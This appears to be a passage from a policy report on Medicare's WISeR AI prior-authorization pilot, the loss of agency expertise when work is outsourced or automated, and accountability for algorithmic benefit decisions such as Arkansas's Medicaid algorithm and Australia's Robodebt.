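CMS's main safeguard is that a licensed clinician must review every refusal. Approvals of advance requests don't need this review, so software can handle the easy ones quickly while a person stays involved where a mistake would do most harm. However, the clinician reviews refusals for the vendor, which earns money if they stand. The clinician may also defer to the software, as people who check algorithms tend to do, and how often that happens in this pilot is unknown.

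If the software approves clear cases and sends the rest to clinicians, the threshold the vendor sets for approval determines how many patients are at risk of refusal. With a stricter threshold, the vendor has to pay for more of the clinicians' time, but it also has more chances to earn a share of the savings.

CMS also limits a vendor to one payment per patient and service, however often a doctor resubmits a request, and the vendor bears the cost of each new review. Doctors can ask to discuss a resubmission with another clinician. CMS argues that these rules encourage vendors to decide correctly the first time. They probably do when doctors persist, but a wrong refusal costs the vendor little if the doctor rarely resubmits.

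A vendor gets no payment for a refusal that a doctor or patient overturns on appeal, and CMS can take back money it has already paid. This safeguard is likely to work better for claims refused after treatment, since the doctor has already done the work and wants the fee, than for refusals in advance, when the patient may never get the treatment and so there would be no claim to appeal.

The remaining checks depend on CMS itself. The agency has promised to audit regularly whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules, and it can demand a corrective action plan from a vendor that performs poorly. Audits don't require a complaint, so they could catch wrong refusals that nobody challenged. Their effectiveness will depend on how many files CMS examines and whether its own reviewers can recognize a bad decision.

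Doctors can be exempted from the reviews for one year if Virtix Health, the Washington vendor, approves at least 80% of their requests, according to its update *WISeR Model*. Virtix notified the first group on June 1, 2026. The exemption should save many doctors time, but the vendor's decisions determine who qualifies, so a vendor that refuses too many requests will also exempt too few doctors.

### The first three months

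EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for the pilot's records. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) presented about 1,000 pages of them in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) added more than 800 pages in October. The records include contracts, weekly status reports, doctors' complaints and letters between CMS and the vendors.

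At least one vendor was not ready. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the Ohio vendor, told CMS that its software would lack some functions and that it had not fully tested it. The company blamed changing requirements and a lack of time to test the system with doctors. It planned to approve every request automatically until the software was complete, and called this "the only path available" because CMS had decided not to delay. That would have cost Innovaccer money, since approvals earn nothing. CMS was also making late changes. The guide's version history dates a revision of the payment method to December 23, nine days before the start.

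Between January and March, CMS wrote to four of the six vendors about their performance. Hanson reported on the letters and the firms' replies.

| Vendor | CMS's letter (2026) | The problem | The firm's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three | It took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most of the causes |
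| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Its online portal, due on January 5, was still not working by an extended deadline of February 5 | No written reply in the released records |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | It had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients | It had joined about a month after the others, and the faults were technical and did not affect clinical review |
| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17 | Some letters were blank or incomplete, and its "denial patterns" raised questions about whether it was following guidance | No written reply in the released records |

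CMS demanded a corrective action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold payments. Zyter told the agency that it was meeting its deadlines as of February 28, the day after CMS's letter. Its point about clinical review may be correct, but a sound decision does little to help a patient if the doctor never receives it.

Most of these complaints concern things that are easy to check. CMS can count unsent letters and see whether a portal works, and it used that information within weeks. Checking whether thousands of refusals were medically right is much harder. CMS raised this only in its letter to Virtix, where it asked questions but did not find a breach.

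EFF, citing a March 30 status update, reports that two vendors had refused more than 20,000 requests in three months and that one of them, Virtix, had refused more than it approved. CMS chose the pilot's services because it suspected waste, so a high refusal rate could mean that the vendors were finding it. It could also mean that doctors were leaving documents out of an unfamiliar form, or that vendors were refusing proper care. The totals don't distinguish between these explanations or show how many patients got treatment after a resubmission.

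Long waits are better documented. One request went unanswered for 83 days. In a feedback survey about Innovaccer in March, a medical provider reported cases that had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number, while patients had to cancel surgery. Others described patients in tears from pain. These accounts come from people who chose to fill in a feedback form, so they can't show how common such delays were. The tracking number also passes from Medicare's claims system to the regular contractor and then to the vendor, so the delays could have arisen at any of the three.

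The fullest public account of the effect on patients comes from Washington State. In April the state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, published the results. The hospitals reported that procedures they used to complete in about two weeks were taking four to eight weeks just to get approval, and that they had added staff to handle the paperwork. The sample is small and covers only one vendor, Virtix, and the hospitals have an interest in the result because refusals cost them income. But exaggeration alone probably doesn't explain a wait that doubles or quadruples, and CMS had itself received several complaints about Virtix.

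CMS says the pilot doesn't change what Medicare covers and has promised to refine it in response to feedback. Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that federal health officials believe prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but that doctors and patients have complained about the trial, calling it "horrendous". House Democrats complained in their June letter that CMS had still not released comprehensive data.

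### Was it the AI, the pay or the rush?

The records are good evidence that the vendors performed badly at first, under a pay rule that rewards refusal, but much weaker evidence of why. The pilot introduced new software, a new way of paying reviewers and a new requirement for doctors on the same day, and the released records don't compare the results with those of similar patients elsewhere.

The rushed start is enough to explain the late letters and the missing portal, since a vendor paid a flat fee would have had the same trouble with unfinished software. Innovaccer's plan to approve everything is also hard to explain by the pay rule, because a share of savings would have given the company a reason to deny requests.

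The pay rule may have made some problems worse. Vendors earn nothing from an approval, so apart from the quality adjustment and the risk of penalties, they have little financial reason to approve requests quickly. The rule could also explain high refusal rates. But Virtix's letter alone does not establish this, because all six vendors work under the same basic rule and there are no vendors on ordinary pay to compare them with.

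Less is known about the AI than about the rest of the pilot. EFF asked CMS for any tests of the vendors' systems for accuracy, bias or made-up information, but EFF's list of the documents released so far mentions none. Without such tests, it is impossible to tell whether the software recommended bad refusals, whether clinicians overruled good recommendations, or whether the decisions were mostly right and only the letters were late.

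CMS could separate these causes. It could pay some vendors a flat fee for each review and keep the others on a share of savings, then compare their refusals of similar requests. Independent clinicians could test the software by reviewing a random sample of past requests without seeing its recommendations. The regular contractors already handle prior authorization for a few services on cost-based pay, so they offer a rougher comparison. CMS has contracted for an evaluation, and later results should at least show whether the vendors improved once the initial faults were fixed.

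### GAO's decision and the attempts at repeal

In December 2025 four Democratic senators asked GAO whether CMS should have sent Congress the notice announcing the pilot. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, an agency must submit a new rule to both chambers and to the head of GAO before the rule takes effect. Congress then has 60 days in which it can use special procedures to reject the rule. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes CMS, had not submitted the notice. It argued that the notice was guidance, which the act didn't cover.

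GAO disagreed in decision B-337994, issued May 12, 2026. The act exempts procedural rules unless they substantially affect the rights or obligations of people outside the agency. GAO accepted that the notice set out procedures, but found that they could change the outcome of claims, even though Medicare's coverage criteria stayed the same. The notice was therefore a rule, and CMS should have submitted it. The department had informally told some members and committees about the pilot, but GAO did not consider that enough.

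Hanson also quotes GAO's conclusion that the notice "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies. To make the pilot possible, CMS had waived legal provisions that might have restricted who could carry out prior authorization. But GAO was deciding only whether Congress should have received the notice. It did not rule on the pay formula, any individual refusal, or whether CMS may lawfully give such decisions to private firms, which depends partly on what counts as an inherently governmental function. HCC Buddy's *Medicare's WISeR AI prior-auth model still binds your claims* explains that the decision neither invalidated the pilot nor ordered CMS to stop it.

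It did give opponents a way to force a vote. In July Senator Ron Wyden, one of the four who had written to GAO, tried to bring up a resolution to repeal the pilot, and the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines against considering it. Some Republicans opposed the pilot too. A month earlier the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything similar in traditional Medicare.

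That bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap spending law that left the pilot running. CMS has said it may add companies, regions and services in later years. An internal plan from June 2025 lists air ambulances, cancer treatment and MRI scans as possible additions, some of which would need much faster decisions than the first 13 services. The stopgap law expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents another chance to attach a ban to a spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3.

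## How an agency loses the judgment it needs to supervise

Any agency that hands over work needs people who can recognize a bad decision, as CMS does to audit the WISeR vendors. Most of these people learned to judge the work by doing it, so an agency that stops doing the work may gradually run out of people who can supervise it.

This loss can lead an agency to contract out even more work. An agency pays a firm to do a task, and the employees who used to do it retire, change jobs or join the firm. The agency doesn't replace them, because it no longer has that work for new people to do. After some years nobody there can write a precise specification or tell good work from bad. The agency then hires a second firm to write the specification or check the first firm's work, and its remaining staff get even less practice.

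### The smart buyer

The idea of smart-buyer capacity comes from *Sharing Power* (Kettl, 1994), a study of US contracting in areas such as nuclear weapons production and the cleanup of toxic waste sites. Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, found that government was often a poor judge of what it bought and that the problems grew where competition was weak, and he wanted it to become a "smart buyer".

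In *Contracting Fairness*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Kettl (2016) divided contracting into three tasks: specifying what to buy, choosing a good supplier and checking the result. To show what can go wrong, he described a firm the government hired to investigate people for security clearances. Part of the firm's pay depended on the number of clearances it approved, and it certified unfinished investigations as complete.

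Kettl told the subcommittee that contracting can save money and bring in expertise. He praised the US tax agency for modernizing its information systems with outside experts whom its own senior IT officials managed closely. But he said that "being a smart buyer requires smart employees" and warned that an agency could lose capacity if it relied too heavily on contractors for its long-term work.

Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington of University College London make a harsher argument about consultancies in their book *The Big Con*. Radanović (2024), in *Book review*, says the book asks what happens to the "brain" of an organization when someone else does the work. In an interview with Green, in *How Consultants Mangle Government*, Mazzucato described a self-fulfilling prophecy. Politicians who think the civil service is incompetent don't invest in it, so civil servants do less, learn less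 and need consultants more. Mazzucato and Collington's examples include Deloitte's work on Britain's Covid testing system, which cost over £1 million a day. They chose these examples to make their case, so they don't show how often consultants leave an agency weaker.

*The political economy of digital government* (Margetts and Dunleavy, 2024) draws on interviews with more than 45 senior officials, politicians and technology leaders in the United States, Britain and Australia. From the 1980s on, governments contracted out their IT, sometimes whole departments at a time, and many agencies lost even the expertise to be an "intelligent customer". Before 2010, many officials had no internet access at work and could look at their own department's online services only at home, so they probably couldn't have told a supplier what was wrong with those services.

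### Can people judge work they can't do?

Some scholars reject the loop's assumption that an agency needs people who can do the work in order to buy it well. Kelman argued in *Remaking Federal Procurement* that a buyer need not know how to produce what it buys. In his view, it has to plan the purchase, pick the supplier and administer the contract, and those skills differ from the skills of making computers or running a school.

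This argument is convincing for a computer, which an agency can switch on and test, but less convincing for a decision about a person. To find out whether a disability claim deserved a refusal, someone has to read the file and decide the claim again, so checking a decision takes much the same skill as making one. An agency without skilled typists can therefore probably buy an AI system that transcribes forms, but it will struggle to supervise one that decides claims unless some of its staff can decide claims well.

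Road repair shows how much a buyer's own skills can be worth. State engineers in the US plan highway resurfacing, and private firms bid to do the work. Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed officials and contractors nationwide and compared their answers with actual project costs. Costs per mile were almost 30% higher in states where respondents rated the transportation department's staff as average than in states where they rated them as moderately good. Costs were also higher where respondents complained more about the expense of consultants. Many contractors blamed consultants' vague plans, since a firm that can't tell what a job involves bids more to cover the risk, and later changes mean an expensive renegotiation.

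These are correlations, and states differ in many ways. Better evidence comes from California, where Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025) studied the retirement of experienced engineers in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*. The retirement of an additional 1% of a district's engineers was associated with a 4.3% rise in the average cost of projects that began that year and delays of about 12 days. The rise in the median cost was about half as large and could be due to chance, so a few expensive projects may account for much of the increase in the average. Retirements also leave more work for the remaining staff, so lost knowledge may explain only part of the added cost and delay.

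The California data also suggest that expertise matters most early in a project, when the main decisions are made. Liscow and colleagues measured an engineer's quality by pay relative to others in the same job. Projects cost about 11% less per mile when the engineer in charge of the whole project was one standard deviation better. A better engineer on the construction site reduced total costs only if the engineer in charge was also good, since the site engineer had to work with decisions that others had already made. If AI projects are similar, an agency should assign its best caseworkers to write the requirements and tests for a system, because later reviewers can do little about a bad design.

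### What consultants did for English hospitals

In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues were among the first to measure whether consultants help a public body perform better. They followed about 120 English hospital trusts, the public organizations that run hospitals, from 2009 to 2013 and compared each trust's spending on consultants with its costs, allowing for differences in size, workload, location and other factors.

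Every £100,000 a trust spent on consultants was associated with about £880 in extra costs on top of the fees. For the average trust, which spent £1.2 million a year, that came to about £10,600. This is a small effect. The more important result may be that the researchers found no measurable gain in efficiency from the spending and no improvement in patients' experience.

The consulting industry objects that the causation could run the other way. CMA Australia's *Management consultants in healthcare do more harm than good* quotes the head of a British trade body, who said that troubled trusts are likely to seek more advice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues had tested for this and found that past spending on consultants predicted inefficiency, while a trust's efficiency did not predict how much it spent on them. This weakens the objection, though a trust might still hire consultants for a problem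 that appears in its accounts only later.

A follow-up study, PolicyBristol's *A consultancy habit?*, reports that trusts that had used consultants heavily went on to use them more, even without any gain in efficiency. That looks like the loop, but the heaviest users also had relatively more managers than other trusts, so a shortage of managers can't explain why they kept buying, though habit or good salesmanship might. Neither study measured what the trusts' own staff knew, so the hospital evidence supports the claim that agencies that buy advice go on to buy more, but not the claim that they lose expertise in between.

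### Three ways AI could cause the same loss

AI could weaken an agency's expertise even if no firm takes over the task. The agency might cut staff as it adopts AI, experienced staff might lose skill because they practice less, and new staff might never acquire the skill because AI handles the cases they would have learned on.

In *‘Dumbsizing’*, Moynihan, Resh and Hollibaugh (2026) calculate from official data that the US federal workforce shrank by about 280,000 people, or 12.1%, between January 2025 and August 2026. In the first year about one in six employees left, mostly by resigning or retiring. The largest group took the government's offer of several months' paid leave in return for resigning. The offer was open to good and bad performers alike, and Moynihan and colleagues point out that people with marketable skills had the most reason to accept it.

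The cuts affected employees both early and late in their careers. The share of employees over 50 fell from 40% to 35.7% in two years, and the share under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9%, compared with more than 19% in the private sector. An agency that loses both groups has fewer people who know the work and fewer who could learn it from them. These figures cover the whole federal government and don't show whether AI prompted anyone to leave. The cuts are relevant because they happened while agencies were adopting AI, which needs supervision.

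Skill loss among experienced staff is harder to show. A caseworker who does badly when the software is down may just lack a useful tool, like an accountant without a spreadsheet. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) makes this distinction and argues that the right comparison is with someone who worked differently over the same period. It also reviews the recent studies, which mostly concern medicine and education.

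The study closest to an experienced official's situation examined qualified doctors doing their normal job. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after doctors had routinely used AI in colonoscopies, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, less often when working without AI than before they had used it. The study was observational, so other changes over the same period, such as in the mix of patients, could have contributed to the decline.

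Vicente and colleagues (2025) gave medical trainees advice from an AI system with a systematic bias. When the trainees later made decisions on their own, they repeated the bias. They were also slightly more accurate on cases where the AI had been right, so they had learned something useful from it. For supervision, this is more worrying than rustiness, because someone who has picked up the system's errors is likely to see them as normal, while someone who is only out of practice may still notice an odd decision.

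The effect of AI on people's skill seems to depend on how they use it. In a 2026 experiment by Cabitza and Vicente, participants' later diagnoses without AI depended on how the AI support had worked, and especially on whether they got feedback after each case. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues caution that the participants may only have become quicker to give a particular diagnosis, rather than better at telling cases apart. If feedback does protect skill, many officials lack that protection. A benefits officer who wrongly refuses a claim may never find out unless the claimant appeals.

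None of these studies tested officials, and skill at spotting a growth on a screen may fade at a very different rate from skill at applying eligibility rules to a file. The studies make it plausible that caseworkers would lose some ability, but they give no basis for estimating how much or how soon. An agency also can't find out just by asking its staff. Fernandes and colleagues (2026) found that people solved logic problems better with AI but judged their own performance inaccurately.

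New staff may be at greater risk, since they have no existing skill to rely on. A benefits office might start its recruits on simple claims to teach them what an ordinary file looks like. If AI decides all the simple claims, the first file a recruit sees will be a difficult one. Senior colleagues could help, but they may be scarce. One official in Liscow and colleagues' road survey complained that the departure of experienced staff "makes it difficult to train new hires".

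Evidence on how AI affects learners is mixed. In a classroom experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025), unrestricted AI help greatly improved students' practice work in mathematics but seemed to lower their scores on a later exam without it, though the drop is uncertain because it depends on the statistical method. A tutoring version with more structured help also produced large gains in practice, with no detectable difference in exam scores. Lira and colleagues (2025) found that people who practiced writing with AI later wrote better without it. Recruits could therefore benefit from AI that is set up to teach them, but an agency that buys AI to process claims faster has little reason to set it up that way.

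### How quickly expertise could run down

A simple formula shows how these losses add up:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + d·w

S(t) is the agency's stock of expertise in year t, and it starts at 1. Each year the agency loses a share d of it as people leave or forget. Practice restores expertise in proportion to w, the share of cases that staff still decide. The stock stays at 1 if staff decide every case and falls toward w if they decide fewer.

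Suppose that d is 0.15. The table shows the expertise left after AI takes over some of the cases.

| Share of cases staff decide (w) | After 5 years | After 10 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 60% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 55% | 36% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 45% | 21% | 2% |

The numbers, including the value of d, are illustrative. But the formula shows why the loss might go unnoticed at first. With w at 0.2, the agency still has 88% of its expertise after one year, when managers might evaluate the new system and conclude that nothing is wrong.

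It also separates the effect of a staff cut from the effect of lost practice. If an agency loses 12% of its expertise in one round of departures but hires replacements and has its staff keep deciding every case, its expertise is back to 95% of full strength after five years. If it makes the same cut and also gives AI 80% of the cases, its expertise is down to 50%. The cut explains only about five points of that 50-point shortfall, and the lack of practice explains the rest.

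The formula probably exaggerates the decline in one respect, because it gives every case equal weight as practice. If AI takes the 80% of cases that are routine, and a difficult case teaches as much as three routine ones, staff keep about 43% of their former practice rather than 20%. The agency would then have 68% of its expertise after five years. Experienced staff would benefit more from this than recruits, who may not yet be able to learn much from difficult cases.

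It also ignores how an agency divides the remaining work. If 100 caseworkers share a fifth of the cases, each gets a fifth of the usual practice and all of them may become mediocre. If 20 specialists decide those cases full-time, they can stay as good as before. Those 20 would probably supervise better than 100 caseworkers who are out of practice, although the agency would struggle if several of the specialists left at once.

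### "Untenable" at the Department of Agriculture

In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), said at a conference in Washington that human review of AI was "untenable" because cuts had left USDA without the staff or contract support for it. He said AI tools would have to do the work and then report back (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*).

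Rojas wanted AI agents to have a minimal role and minimal access rights. He would let them run without a person only if the department had a good framework for managing risk, had analyzed its networks and kept a "demilitarized zone", a buffer that separates internal systems from outside ones. He also wanted staff to monitor the networks and tools continuously. He thought vendors needed to do much better, and he favored national regulation of AI.

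Ajay Phogat, an adviser to the chief information officer of US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event and wanted to keep humans in the loop. He said someone who gives a gun to a child is still responsible for the consequences. Other officials described ways to keep some control as AI use grows. The agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, for instance, uses only specific models so that it can trust their output, and monitors them continuously.

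Rojas was speaking as a security specialist, so his remarks don't mean that USDA plans to let AI decide on food aid or farm loans without review. His conditions also suit security better than they suit such decisions. Limited access rights can stop an agent from opening the wrong database, and monitoring can show that it tried. Neither would reveal that an agent had misread an applicant's income while staying within its permissions, so someone who understands the eligibility rules would have to check the file.

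Rojas may still be right that an agency with too few staff can't check everything. A person who has to approve hundreds of outputs a day may not catch many errors anyway. But such an agency can often review a sample of cases, and his argument is much weaker against sampling.

### How AI could add to an agency's expertise

AI could also slow the loop or reverse it. Some of what experienced people know is in rules and old files, which AI can search. Liscow and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation may be one reason experienced road engineers are so valuable, since new ones don't know all the requirements. An AI assistant that finds the right standard, or flags a detail missing from a plan, could give a new engineer some of a retired colleague's knowledge.

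Another respondent to the road survey said that older employees tend to listen to contractors about how to build a project, while newer ones go "by-the-book". People rarely write down how they judge when to depart from the rules, so an AI system trained on an agency's documents may not learn to do it.

AI could also replace some consultants. An agency that used to pay a firm to draft its road plans might draft them itself with AI. Its engineers would regain practice only if they made the choices in those plans and learned from the results. If they just forwarded what the AI system wrote, they would get no more practice than when the firm drafted the plans. There would be some demand for bringing this work back into the agency, since Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, reports that 64% of state officials and 78% of contractors see outsourcing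 as a concern.

A small staff might also get more done. A State Department official estimated at the Washington conference that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week. A team of 20 would save 40 hours, a full work week for one person, and could spend that time checking decisions. But the estimate comes from the department that runs the chatbot, and a manager under pressure to save money could cut a post instead.

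AI can also help staff choose which cases to check. They could decide some cases themselves and look closely at those where the AI system disagreed with them. This would save a lot of effort, but it would miss mistakes that both the staff and the system make. Those may become more common if staff pick up the system's biases, as the medical trainees did.

### Reserving cases for staff

The most direct remedy is to keep some cases for staff to decide as practice. The agency should choose them at random from the whole caseload, so that recruits get some simple ones to learn on and the agency can also measure how well the AI system is doing. Staff should decide each case before they see the system's answer. A senior colleague could then go through any cases where they and the system disagreed, to give them the feedback that caseworkers usually lack.

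An agency has to reserve a much larger share of cases to keep its staff in practice than to measure how often they disagree with the AI system. Suppose an agency handles 50,000 claims a year and reserves 1,000 for staff to judge. If staff disagree with the system on about 10% of these, the agency can estimate the overall rate of disagreement to within about two percentage points, which is good enough for many purposes. But 1,000 claims are only 2% of the caseload, and with w at 0.02 the agency in the example loses more than half of its expertise in five years. An audit program can therefore produce good statistics for years while the people who run it get worse at judging individual cases.

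Reserving more cases for staff costs money. If a claim takes $100 of staff time, reserving 20% of the 50,000 claims costs $1 million a year, and a budget office will ask what it gets in return. If the AI system is faster or more accurate, reserving cases may also be unfair to the claimants whose cases staff decide. The agency could reduce the unfairness by comparing the staff's answer with the AI system's before it sends out a decision, and by using closed cases for some of the training. Closed cases are cheap and harm nobody, but staff may take them less seriously than open ones.

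Agencies can also keep advice in-house. Collington told Green that Denmark's government, elected in 2019, decided to halve its spending on consultants and set up its own consultancy inside the public sector, so that departments would not suddenly be short of help. The University of Bristol's *Improving NHS efficiency through internal management consultancy* also recommends internal consultants to keep skills within the health service. A similar unit for AI could test systems for many agencies, which would suit small ones that can't employ their own specialists. Its staff would know less about disability claims or farm loans than the people who handle them, so each agency would still need some of its own experts.

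Better pay might keep those experts from leaving. Liscow and colleagues estimate that in California the extra cost of losing experienced engineers to retirement is about six times what the state saves in salaries and benefits, and they conclude that the state would save money by matching private pay. The state's engineers in charge of projects earn $154,000 a year on average, including benefits, while senior engineers in private firms earn between $210,000 and $380,000. Paying more to keep the few caseworkers who can tell when an AI system is wrong might also save money, but a benefits office may never learn how much harm its wrong refusals do, whereas a road department can see the cost of a bad plan in the bids it receives.

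## Who answers for a decision when staff, vendor and model all contribute

An agency that keeps its experts may still not know who is responsible for a bad decision. In 2007 the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability as having three parts. Whoever acted must explain and justify their conduct, someone else (such as a court, parliament or tribunal) can question and judge them, and they may face consequences. A benefits office that explains its refusals clearly is transparent, but it isn't accountable if nobody can overrule or penalize it.

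Delegation makes accountability harder because more people contribute to each decision. When many officials contribute to an outcome, it is hard to say which of them is to blame, a difficulty the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. Hiring a firm adds more contributors, and a legislature can't question or discipline a firm's staff as easily as its own officials. The problem is worst when the people who know what went wrong are not the ones who can fix it or would be penalized for it.

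### One refusal and six contributors

Suppose a man applies for a low-income benefit, and his payslip includes a one-off payment for unused vacation. An AI system counts the payment as regular monthly income and drafts a refusal, which an official approves. The table traces the decision through each contributor. The "integrator" is the vendor that adapts a general-purpose model to the agency's rules.

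| Contributor | Part in the refusal | Information available | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Sets the income limit | The purpose of the limit, but not this claim | Voters |
| Agency leaders | Choose the system and approve its use | The policy and the contract, but often not how the system reads a claim | Ministers, legislators and courts |
| Integrator | Writes the system's instructions and tests it | The setup and the test results, but not unusual claims that the tests left out | The agency, through the contract |
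| Model developer | Trains the underlying model | The training data and the model's general weaknesses, but not this agency's rules | Its customers, who may not include the agency |
| AI system | Reads the payslip and drafts the refusal | The documents in the file | Nobody, although the agency can switch it off |
| Reviewing official | Approves the refusal | The file and the draft, but perhaps not how the system calculated the income | The official's managers |

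Each of these people and firms may have done a passable job. The integrator tested the system on ordinary payslips. The developer knew that its model sometimes misread pay records, but didn't know this agency would rely on it to read them. The official saw an income above the limit and had a hundred more files to get through.

A court can hold the agency responsible for the whole decision and overturn the refusal without finding out whose mistake it was. That may be all this applicant needs, but the next person with vacation pay will get the same refusal unless someone traces the error and has the power to correct it. The reviewing official is probably the easiest person to discipline, but had little chance to prevent the mistake.

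### A bought algorithm in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person should get from Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. A nurse's assessment entitled Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, to 56 hours of care a week from his parents, according to *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020). The state's Department of Human Services then began setting the hours with an algorithm. Ledgerwood and other recipients sued, alleging that the change had cut their hours by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*.

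*The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that department officials could not explain the cuts and admitted they did not know how the system worked. The system's creators and vendors were also unable or unwilling to explain it. In court, the department and its partners conceded that they had missed errors the recipients' side found, and that they often lacked the expertise to find them.

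Several of those involved could point to someone else. Brant Fries, the University of Michigan professor who designed the algorithm, said he had advised the state to phase in any cuts and to let people adjust the results. In his view officials ignored him, and in IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care* he called what they did "really stupid". The Arkansas Department of Human Services said federal officials had approved its program on the understanding that it would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that a federal official also told the state it could not go back to letting nurses set the hours.

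A state judge temporarily barred the department from cutting the recipients' hours, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld the order in 2017. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled that the department had not given adequate public notice before adopting the algorithm, according to the Associated Press (2018). When the department responded with an emergency rule, he suspended it and held the department in contempt, though the Arkansas Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding. The department therefore had to answer for how it had adopted the algorithm, but the courts did not need to decide who was responsible for the errors in it.

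The state Supreme Court also held that recipients could challenge the system without first going through individual appeals. This mattered because, as Tech Policy Press points out, a person who wins an individual appeal gets their care back but the algorithm stays the same, so the next person has to appeal too.

### In-house systems in Idaho and Australia

Governments can also keep formulas secret when they build them themselves. Idaho developed its own formula for home-care budgets, and when it introduced a new version around 2011, some people's funds fell by as much as 42%. The state refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit revealed that officials had thrown away most of their data because it was flawed and built the formula on the rest. According to the lawyer who led the case, officials who heard appeals would say they lacked the authority and expertise to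 question the result.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows even more clearly that accountability can fail when no outsider makes the decision. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The tax office held annual incomes, but benefits depended on income in each two-week period, so the department's system spread the annual figure evenly over the year.

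Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. The annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would assign this person A$1,000 of income for every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt. The department expected people to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

The calculation was easy to understand. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. Terry Carney, a welfare scholar who sat on the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal to the next level, where rulings were public, and it kept using the method for other people. It did not concede in court until November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful.

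A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses to testify, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. A further investigation found in 2024 that 12 current and former public servants, including two former department heads, had broken their code of conduct. Some had left the public service by then, which limited the penalties they could face.

Robodebt suggests that being able to explain an algorithm is not enough to ensure accountability. Australian officials had the kind of explanation Arkansas lacked, as well as legal advice and adverse rulings, but for four years nobody with the power to stop the scheme did so. An agency could therefore avoid vendors, use simple arithmetic and keep full control of its software, and still go a long time without answering for its decisions.

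### Why courts need an agency's real reasons

US law tries to prevent this partly by making agencies give reasons. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, courts must set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency fails this test if it relies on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider, or ignores an important aspect of the problem. To check for either failure, a judge must know what the agency considered.

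The stated reason also has to be the real one. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the department wanted the question before it had that reason. If courts accepted any plausible explanation, an agency could decide first and find a lawful justification later.

AI can produce this problem even when no one intends to mislead. The Regulatory Review notes that a model's explanation of its answer may not be the reason it produced that answer. A refusal letter might cite a missing document when the result depended on the claimant's address, so the claimant would send the document and be refused again.

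Courts can't read officials' minds either, so they usually examine the procedure an agency followed. Arvind Salem argues in the same article that this compromise works better for human officials than for AI. Judges have to tolerate human imperfection because government needs people, whereas it could stop using a particular model. Officials also swear an oath, and the law protects those who report wrongdoing.

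This argument is convincing when an official merely passes on a model's answer. It is weaker when the official checks the law and the evidence and would make the same decision for the reasons in the draft. Those reasons are then the official's own, and a court can review them in the usual way even if AI wrote the text. How much work the official did therefore matters more than whether a model took part.

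In *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, Bell (2021) points out that agencies also need explanations for their own purposes. An official who can overrule a system has to know how much weight it gave to a factor such as the claimant's age, or the official may count that factor twice. Bell also warns that managers who replace frontline officials with algorithms will instead have to supervise data specialists, whose work they may understand even less.

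Procurement rules can make explanations harder to get. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Salem in the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes a conflict between the law requiring agencies to give reasons for their decisions and Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's main purchasing rules. Part 12 lets agencies buy commercial products quickly, on terms similar to those other customers get. So a vendor that doesn't tell its ordinary customers how it trained a model doesn't have to tell the government either.

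Attempts to close this gap have had trouble. White House guidance on buying AI binds agencies, but binds a vendor only if the agency gets the terms into the contract. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, proposed a clause that would bind vendors directly on matters such as data control and portability. The technology industry objected that the clause was too vague and threatened intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead, a slower procedure that lets them negotiate for information about training and for the right to audit.

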